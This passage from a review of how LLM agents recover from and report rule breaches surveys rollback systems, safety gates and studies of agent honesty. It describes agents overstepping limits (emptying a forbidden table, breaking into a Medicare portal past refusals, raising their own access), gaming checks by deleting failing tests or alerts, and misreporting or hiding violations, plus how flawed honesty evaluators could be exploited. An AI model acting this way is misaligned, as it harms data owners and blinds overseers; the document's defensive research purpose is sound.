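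Engineers can also restore the agent itself by resetting its plan, notes and conversation to a saved checkpoint, but this changes nothing in the outside world. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a restored agent may repeat a payment because its checkpoint predates the payment. Ordinary software avoids this by attaching a key to each request so the recipient can ignore a duplicate. But a language model writes the request afresh each time, and the new version may not match the old key.

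Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and had a language model annotate each one using a written protocol. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A deviation was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state.

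In one released run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Nobody changed the name back, and resetting the agent would not have restored it. The 95 runs include only failures, so the figures do not show how often agents repair their mistakes in general.

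### Recovery from a log

Research on agents has paid little attention to recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. It finds more work on storing and retrieving this information than on governing or recovering it, and calls rollback, the undoing of earlier steps, "the rarest capability".

SagaLLM, which Edward Chang and Longling Geng published in 2025, is one system that can compensate for an agent's actions. As Perera and colleagues describe it, a language model first plans the whole job, and a person checks the plan. The model then turns the plan into a program in which every operation has a compensating action. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating actions in reverse order, and SagaLLM then makes a new plan.

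Robust Agent Compensation, or RAC, leaves the planning to the agent and intercepts its tool calls:

1. RAC writes each call to a log, with its inputs, and later adds the result and whether the call completed or failed.
2. If a call fails for a reason that looks temporary, RAC waits and tries again.
3. If the call still fails, RAC asks a language model for an alternative and runs it.
4. If the alternative fails too, RAC works out from the log which steps depended on which. It then compensates for all the completed steps, starting with those on which no other step depends.
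5. RAC gives the agent a report of what it did, and the agent decides how to continue.

RAC searches the developer's settings and the tool's description for a compensating action. The description of "book_flight", for example, may list "cancel_flight" as its reverse. If RAC finds nothing there, it queries the model, which also determines the inputs, such as the booking's confirmation number.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC and SagaLLM with a plain agent and with the same agent given recovery instructions in its prompt. On a set of simulated airline service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM each succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the plain agent. Declining a task also counted as success if the agent left no side effects. On one planning task that every system solved in all three attempts, SagaLLM used about 250,000 tokens (the units in which models read and write text), while RAC used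 about 10,000.

Perera and colleagues also wrote three tasks whose prompts did not list the possible failures. The table gives the number of successes in three attempts, first with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4.

| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that break down temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
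| Schedule jobs when a machine breaks down for good | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Book three flights when the third booking always fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

The flight task is closest to a duty of repair, because the agent has to cancel two bookings that succeeded. RAC did this twice with the older model and never with the newer one. Three attempts are too few to say much about either model, but they show that the method is less mechanical than it looks, because ordinary code keeps the log and determines the order, but a language model chose the compensating actions in most of these tests. Perera and colleagues suspect that hallucination caused the drop with GPT-5.4. They also tried a version with hand-written compensating actions, but report no results for it on the flight task.

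The comparison may also be unfair to SagaLLM, because its published code did not run properly for Perera and colleagues, who got no reply from its developers and repaired it themselves.

### The database agent with a recovery log

Suppose the database agent is moving a company's bookings to a new table, with RAC switched on. The owner has approved every step except emptying the old table, which she wants to keep for another month, but the agent empties it anyway.

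| Step | Tool call | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | create the new table | delete the new table |
| 2 | copy the bookings into it | remove the copied bookings |
| 3 | empty the old table | copy those bookings back from the new table |
| 4 | connect the website to the new table | reconnect it to the old table |

If step 4 fails and RAC finds no alternative, it compensates for steps 3, 2 and 1 in that order. If it started with step 1, it would first delete the new table, which holds the only copy of the bookings. The old table is full again at the end, as the duty to restore requires. But RAC meets that duty by luck. It acts because the website failed to connect, and it has no record of the owner's ban.

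If step 4 succeeds, RAC does nothing. All four calls have returned without an error, as the deletion call at PocketOS did, and the log marks each as completed. The old table stays empty. A system that responds only to technical failures cannot respond to a violation that works as the agent intended.

A separate check could fill this gap. RAC lets developers describe a "semantic error" in a prompt, and a model then checks the agent's work for it. The company could describe an unapproved change to the production database, and RAC would start a rollback whenever the model found one. However, RAC always rolls back everything, so it would undo all four steps even though the owner objected to only one. Any bookings customers had made since the switch would be lost with the new table.

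Tallam gives a policy engine, a program that checks the agent's actions against the company's rules, six possible responses, including rollback, pausing the agent and referring the decision to a person. The engine can respond at any stage, even after a tool call has succeeded. In this design, permission to act under a condition includes permission to compensate for the action if the condition later fails. This covers an approved change whose approval lapses, but if nobody approved the change, there is no permission to extend and the company must authorise the restore separately. Tallam has measured the core of the policy engine but has not tested the whole design on a benchmark with live agents.

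RAC has another weakness when data cannot be recovered. If it finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because an agent may print some text, and a system that raised an error whenever it could not "unprint" something would be unusable. But deleting a table that has no backup also has no compensating action. RAC would treat the deletion as harmless, and nothing would prompt anyone to tell the owner which data are lost. If a compensating action exists but fails, RAC does log the error and send it to the user. Tallam's advance sorting would distinguish the deletion from the printing if someone had sorted both correctly.

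### Detecting violations as they happen

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a system that combines a veto with monitoring and recovery. They compared it with other methods, including two filters that check an action only before it starts, modelled on the robot systems AutoRT and RoboGuard. They ran 1,000 trials of each method on a simulated robot arm on a mobile base. Some trials included forbidden requests, some included violations during an action, such as excessive force, and some included failures such as a missed grasp.

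| Result | No safeguards | AutoRT-style filter | RoboGuard-style filter | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests blocked | 0% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Violations detected during an action | 0% | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Successful recoveries | 33.4% | 32.0% | 38.3% | 90.7% |
| Successful rollbacks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53.3% |

The filters prevented forbidden actions as well as the full system did, but they hardly helped once something had gone wrong. This fits the earlier argument about vetoes, though the experiment adds little independent support for it. The filters had no monitor or recovery program, so they could not detect or roll back anything. Qin and colleagues also set the monitor's average chance of noticing a violation at 60%, then measured 61.3%. The rollback rate likewise depends on odds they chose and on how some actions have no rollback.

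When Qin and colleagues set the monitor's chance of detection to zero, the system still recovered in 90.5% of the recovery trials, so recovery in those trials did not depend on the monitor detecting anything. In practice, an agent's unapproved change is not repaired until something detects it, so the 90.7% figure does not estimate how often such a system would correct a violation. They have not yet tested the system on a physical robot.

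### Keeping the evidence

After a check flags a violation, the easiest way for an agent to clear the flag may be to remove whatever triggered it. Chang and Geng (2026) give the examples of an agent that deletes failing tests or suppresses an alert. Every later check then passes, although the fault is still there. Their system, Mnemosyne, therefore does not let a repair clear its own trigger by deleting, reversing or obscuring the evidence for it, unless the system has verified that the underlying condition is resolved.

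This rule matters especially for contrary-to-duty obligations because a program derives them by factual detachment, which needs the fact of the breach. If the agent deletes the record of an unapproved change, the program finds no resulting duty, even though the agent still has one. The ban on unapproved changes is less vulnerable because it applies whatever the records contain.

Mnemosyne treats everything a language model generates as a proposal. The gate, a fixed program, checks each proposal against declared constraints and either admits or rejects it. Admitted operations go into a log that nobody can edit. The system computes the current state from this log, leaving out any operation that a later one has reversed. If the database agent proposed to reinsert the bookings and delete the alert about the missing approval, the gate could admit the first proposal and reject the second.

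The exception for resolved conditions needs careful wording. Suppose the company defines the trigger as "the old table is empty". Copying the bookings back resolves this condition, so the rule no longer protects the alert. The log would still contain the deletion, but somebody would have to look for it. If the trigger is "the agent made an unapproved change", restoring the data can't resolve it, because the agent will still have made the change. A company that wants to hear about every violation, including those the agent has repaired, needs the second wording.

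The gate also rejects a compensating action that would leave other operations without something they depend on. In the example above, it would not let the agent delete the new table while the website was still using it.

Of the systems in this section, Mnemosyne comes closest to representing a contrary-to-duty obligation directly. It can store an obligation as a record with a trigger, a further condition, a remedy and an expiry date. When the trigger occurs, a program proposes that the obligation is due, and the gate has to admit that proposal before anything can propose a remedy. The trigger doesn't have to be a technical failure, so the company could use an unapproved change as the trigger.

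Chang and Geng report that the system rejected every violation they targeted in nine safety benchmarks while admitting valid work. In a small trial, four language models submitted 80 proposals, and none led to an invalid entry in the log. Of the 40 proposals made mid-task, the gate admitted 24 and rejected 16. These results hold only for the declared constraints, and Chang and Geng do not claim that the system detects hazards the constraints omit. Their proofs also assume that every change goes through the gate. An agent that can call the cloud provider directly, like the one at PocketOS, could bypass the gate and delete a database.

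### Breaking rules during recovery

The alternative that RAC requests may omit a safeguard. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a safeguard tool fails. The researchers gave seven language models twelve tasks in which the agent had to back up a file before changing it, scan a document before uploading it, or validate its access before querying a database. Some runs had no fault, some had a random fault, and some had a fault in the safeguard. The researchers judged the outcome from the files, uploads and queries, not from the agents' own reports.

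| Condition | Safeguard missing at any point | Safeguard dropped after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 84 of 251 runs (33.5%) | – |
| Random fault | 37.2% | 9 of 247 runs (3.6%) |
| Fault in the safeguard | 49.4% | 41 of 249 runs (16.5%) |

In 39 of the 50 runs where the agent dropped the safeguard after a fault, it still completed the task, so a company that checked only whether the work was done would have missed the dropped safeguard in those 39 runs.

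Safeguards were also missing in a third of the runs without faults, so recovery was only part of the problem. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a safeguard after a fault, but in 25 of its 36 runs with a fault in the safeguard, it had worked without protection from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept the safeguard in all 36 of its such runs. Most of the seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may differ for current models.

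In a further experiment with 1,296 runs, Ma and colleagues found 68 in which the agent continued without protection even though a verification tool had correctly reported to it that the safeguard was not in place.

These agents had not broken any rule before the fault, so the experiment does not directly test contrary-to-duty obligations, but a repair can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the database agent must save the current bookings before it loads an old backup, and the service that saves them is down. If the agent loads the backup anyway, it fulfils its duty to restore the old data but destroys the current bookings. If it then saved the table, the file would have the right name but contain the old data, so a check has to examine the file's contents as well as whether the agent ran the tool.

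Ma and colleagues built a system called ARGUS that stores such requirements separately from the agent's plan, so that the agent cannot drop a requirement by changing the plan. Just before each sensitive operation, ARGUS checks whether the requirements hold for the current version of the data. In a separate experiment of 864 runs, agents lost protection 97 times, always without ARGUS, and never in the 576 runs scheduled with it. Ma and colleagues point out that any gate covering every route should produce this result, and that the result does not prove the system complete for real use.

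With faults in the safeguard, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks when ARGUS only blocked unsafe operations, and 21 of 33 when ARGUS also guided the model towards permitted alternatives. Those alternatives were available in both conditions, so blocking alone left many tasks unfinished that the agent could have completed safely.

Permission for a repair can also become invalid while the repair is under way. In 112 scripted cases, Ma and colleagues withdrew, changed or otherwise invalidated an approval after an operation was planned but before it was executed. A version of ARGUS that checked the approval again just before execution rejected all of the operations, while a version that relied on the original approval rejected none. For example, the owner of a database might approve a restore at 9:10 and withdraw the approval at 9:15 because investigators want to examine the database as it is.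 An agent that checks again will stop with the table still empty, and it should tell the owner which bookings are missing.

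## Reporting and admitting a breach (2023 to 2026)

An agent that has to stop halfway through a restore can still tell the owner which bookings are missing. The agent's operator (the company that runs it) could also do so if it has the logs, as could the developer that trained the model if it is monitoring how people use it. If each of the three expects another to make the report, no one will tell the owner.

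On Ross's account, a duty of reparation comes from one's own earlier wrong, so whoever committed the breach would have the duty to report it. Laws often assign reporting duties differently.

### Duties that pass to somebody else

Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, finds contrary-to-duty obligations in the European Union's main law on AI. Article 20 requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system if they have reason to think it breaks the rules. Under Article 36, the public authority that appoints organisations to assess such systems must restrict, suspend or withdraw an organisation's appointment if it concludes that the organisation is failing in its obligations. The secondary duty in Article 36 therefore falls on a different party from the one that committed the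 breach.

A company could write a similar rule for its database, requiring the operator to tell the owner if the agent makes an unapproved change. The chain ¬c ⊗ t cannot express this rule because it does not specify who has to do what. Lawniczak tried two ways of adding this information to Carmo and Jones's logic. The more flexible one can assign a duty to a chosen group of agents, but it has trouble representing contrary-to-duty obligations.

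The duty in Article 20 also depends on what the provider has reason to believe, whereas the formulas for the database agent depend only on what happened. If the duty required actual knowledge, a provider could avoid it by never reading its logs. The Act's phrase "reason to consider" makes that harder.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the developer of a frontier model to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.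 An agent that emptied a booking table would not normally trigger the duty, and the report goes to the state, not to the owner of the data.

When a reporting deadline starts at discovery, the developer has some control over when it begins. *Deviant Machines* (2026) points out that the organisation operating an agent also controls the record, the labels and the timing of disclosure. In the training runs behind two cases that OpenAI reported, its monitors covered only 20% of the samples. Anthropic's first scan of its own records missed one of four incidents. *Deviant Machines* tentatively concludes that neither of the two legal regimes it examines applies to operators.

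### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes close to stating a contrary-to-duty obligation. It asks the model to stop and address any rogue behaviour it discovers in itself, and to report it to the people it works for even if they have not asked. OpenAI's Model Spec covers disclosure under its general rules on honesty and side effects. It counts openness about the assistant's own actions as part of honesty, and it tells an assistant working autonomously to stay within an agreed scope, keep side effects small and reversible, and communicate them.

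Both documents favour the database agent telling the owner about an unapproved change. Anthropic's wording more clearly covers an agent that undoes the change without telling the owner, because the breach itself is the reason to report. Under a rule about side effects, an agent might reason that a fully restored table leaves no side effect to mention.

Both documents tell the model to report mainly to the people it works for. If an agent breaks into a stranger's server, its operator or developer has to tell the server's owner.

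### Can models work out what they owe?

A model with such instructions still has to infer that a duty now applies to it. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested five models, all now old, on 11 inference patterns with one premise, such as inferring "permitted" from "obligatory", and 8 with two premises. The best model, GPT-4o, solved 84% of the one-premise problems and 78% of the two-premise ones. With one worked example of each pattern in the prompt, it solved 97% and 92%.

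The benchmark does not test contrary-to-duty cases. The closest pattern is factual detachment from a condition that breaks no rule: if Mia is a first-year student, she must submit assignments; she is a first-year student; so she must submit them. GPT-4o did well on this pattern, but the problem contains no broken duty that might compete with the new one. A test of the database rules would have to include the ban, the breach, the duty to restore, and a question about whether the ban still applies.

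Two of the errors would matter after a breach. GPT-4o did badly on problems where a rule's condition is false. One such mistake is to infer that Mia need not submit assignments because she is not a first-year student. An agent that reasoned this way might conclude that it need not report anything because it made no unapproved change, even though another rule requires a daily report. The models also tended to accept the step from "you must tell the truth" to "you must tell the truth or lie". Standard deontic logic allows this step, and a similar weakening led to the bad advice about James's exam grade.

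*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can choose which cases to check for a breach. Under one rule, the guard must unlock the door if it is sunny. The cases to check are the sunny day and the guard who leaves. Three of nine models chose correctly, while three others chose the sunny day and the guard who was unlocking the door. The paper presents this as an example of errors, so it does not show how common they are. A model auditing the database agent in this way would examine the changes that the agent reported and overlook cases where it reported nothing.

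More elaborate rules remain difficult for models. *DeonticBench* (2026) contains 6,232 tasks that require applying statutes and policies. Every model tested struggled with the hardest tasks, and more reasoning effort did not consistently help.

### What agents report without being asked

In 2023, researchers at Apollo Research showed that GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulation, would trade on an inside tip and hide this from its manager. Later studies measure how often agents report what they did.

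In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated faults such as missing files and denied permissions. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, the agents responded with unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity, such as raising their own access rights or searching files outside the task. In half of these cases, they did not report it to the user. A language model classified the behaviour, using categories the researchers had reviewed.

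Agents also keep quiet about smaller liberties, such as choosing an item when the request is ambiguous. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) includes requests that could refer to more than one item. In one condition where the action was reversible, 11 of the 12 agents that went ahead told the user about the choice in at most half of those runs. This resembles the database agent that restores everything and says nothing. Perhaps agents treat reversible actions as not worth mentioning, but the user may have wanted to choose the item.

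Agents sometimes leave risks they have noticed out of their reports. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) put agents in workspaces where a file with the same name as a software module could run unexpected code. The code ran in 62 trials. The agents expressed awareness of a risk during 46 of them, but mentioned the security issue in only 13 final reports. In three of those reports, the agents denied that the code had run, although independent records showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times.

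These agents had not necessarily broken an explicit rule. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) come closer to a contrary-to-duty test in *The Agent Knew*. They gave four open-weight models tasks in which one fact, such as a line in a policy, made an important action unauthorised. They looked at runs where the model had read this fact and took the action anyway. A judge model compared the model's report on each of these runs with a log of what had happened. The share of false reports was 5%, 7%, 46% or 71%, depending on the model. The judge counted omissions separately, so the share that failed to disclose the violation may be higher.

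The model that broke the rules most often did so in 13% of runs, and 5% of its reports after those violations were false. The model with 71% false reports broke the rules in only 3% of runs, and the most compliant model, which broke them in 2%, had 46% false reports. With only four models, this difference may be chance, but a good record of compliance did not guarantee honesty about a breach.

False claims are also common in everyday coding. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against the agents' own records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of disputed claims, the most common fault was overstated success. For example, one agent said it had made sure that a database's tables existed, but its code discarded every instruction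 to create them. The user found out after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

In that separate set, every agent admitted the error only after a user objected. Yang and colleagues selected the cases for this pattern, so the set can't be used to estimate how often agents admit errors unprompted. It does show that a confession on request, like the one at PocketOS, is weak evidence that the agent would have confessed without being asked.

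### Rewarding an honest report

The simplest remedy is to change what the agent has to fill in. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, showed six models 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, for instance a test program that had crashed. They compared three kinds of instruction:

| Instruction | Responses that falsely claimed success | Useful responses |
|---|---|---|
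| Give an accurate and helpful answer | 22.8% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limits and make no unsupported claims | 9.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in the status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 98.8% |

A failed tool is easier to admit than a broken rule, because the failure is not the agent's fault. When Fayyazi and colleagues tried the same four-part form after violations, it greatly reduced false reports from one model, barely changed them in another, and increased them in a third. Every task in Zhu and colleagues' test involved a failure, so the test also cannot show whether the form makes agents report failures that did not happen.

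Training can also reward the admission itself. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers described a method called confessions. After a model has answered, they ask it for a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. Another model scores this confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and gains more by admitting it. This avoids teaching the model to hide violations, as penalising confessed ones would.

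The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it followed its instructions. If a model misbehaved in 10% of cases, that rate would mean it hid nearly half of its violations. The method does not prevent a breach or restore anything afterwards. The model confesses because the system asks it to, so an operator would have to request a confession after every task and pass the relevant ones to the owner.

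The honesty score can be wrong too. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that if a developer rewards true answers, an agent does best by saying what it believes. Random mistakes by the evaluators need not change this, but if the agent learns what causes the mistakes, it may do better by exploiting them. For example, if the evaluators can see the database's current contents but not its history, a database agent could learn to confess when rows are missing but deny changes it has already reversed.

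### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* says that the agent got around the site's refusals and opened public and non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

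Documents that the government released in November show what happened next, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*:

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public. |
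| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email. |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline. |
| 19 September | A minister's team informs the prime minister's office. |

At least 29 days passed between OpenAI's discovery and its email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". This explanation has some merit, since a hasty notice might have named the wrong system or caused needless alarm, but the portal stayed online and vulnerable throughout. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

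Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his conclusion that it is better to inform people even with partial information. In effect, he separates the duty to say that something has happened from the duty to explain exactly what, and gives them different deadlines. The third database rule combines the two duties by requiring the agent to tell the owner *which* data are lost, so an agent could delay saying anything until it had a complete list. A separate duty to notify the owner at once prevents this delay.

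The choice of inbox also mattered. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard only after nine days. The government caused some of this delay, since Services Australia rated the incident as low in impact, but the sender chose the address. Kwon said his colleagues had thought of the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact technical staff, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. On 10 September, the sender would have met a duty to send a notice, but not a duty to make sure the owner knew.

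The longest delay was the nearly eight weeks between the breach and the date by which OpenAI had recorded it, and finding the breach took a review of billions of runs. The agent could have shortened this delay by reporting the intrusion to OpenAI the same day. That would have given OpenAI a reason to act in June, though OpenAI would still have had to tell Australia.

OpenAI says it now monitors training runs in real time and notifies affected parties immediately. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had alerted the state of New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours. The federal government is considering making reports of AI-related security incidents mandatory, which OpenAI supports. The government also plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

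### Can a machine apologise?

Kwon began his evidence with an apology. Philosophers commonly hold that in a full apology, the wrongdoer acknowledges what happened, accepts responsibility for it, and commits to acting differently. Kwon's statement did all three. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he says that OpenAI should have handled its responsibilities better and describes the changes it has made. The notice to New South Wales is some evidence that the company is keeping its commitment, though it is a single case and comes from OpenAI's own account.

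AI agents already produce apologetic messages. The agent that wiped a production database in July 2026 wrote that the data were gone and that it was to blame. If the company's rules had included a duty to apologise, would this message have met it?

One argument against an agent apologizing is that an apology requires someone who can be responsible. The philosopher Nick Smith holds that a full apology must come from a party with the standing to give it, usually the one who deserves the blame. If a language model cannot deserve blame, then "I am to blame" is either false or a figure of speech. A second problem is that an agent often starts its next session with no memory of the last, so its promise to ask first next time may have no effect on what it does. A language model can also easily produce an apology whenever a user objects, whether or not it did anything wrong.

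A defender can reply that much of an apology's value does not depend on remorse. The owner of an emptied database needs a true account of what happened and an admission that it should not have happened, so that she does not have to prove either. An agent can supply both. People also accept apologies from companies, although nobody thinks a company feels sorry, and Kwon had not personally broken into anything.

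The comparison with companies only partly helps the defender. A company's commitment is worth something because the company can pay compensation, change its procedures and suffer if it breaks its word. A coding agent can usually do none of these things, but its operator can, for example by withdrawing the agent's write access or adding a confirmation step.

Evidence suggests that an admission alone does not satisfy users. In the disputes that Yang and colleagues studied, every agent admitted its error. Excluding the users' first objections, 31% of their messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Some of these messages may have come before the admission, and others may reflect the extra work, since each dispute took an average of 4.3 further user turns.

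A company could therefore divide the duty between the agent and its operator. After an unapproved change, the agent would have to tell the owner at once what it did and which rule it broke. The operator would have to accept responsibility and say what will change. An "I'm sorry" in the agent's message does no harm, provided nobody treats it as fulfilling the operator's duty.
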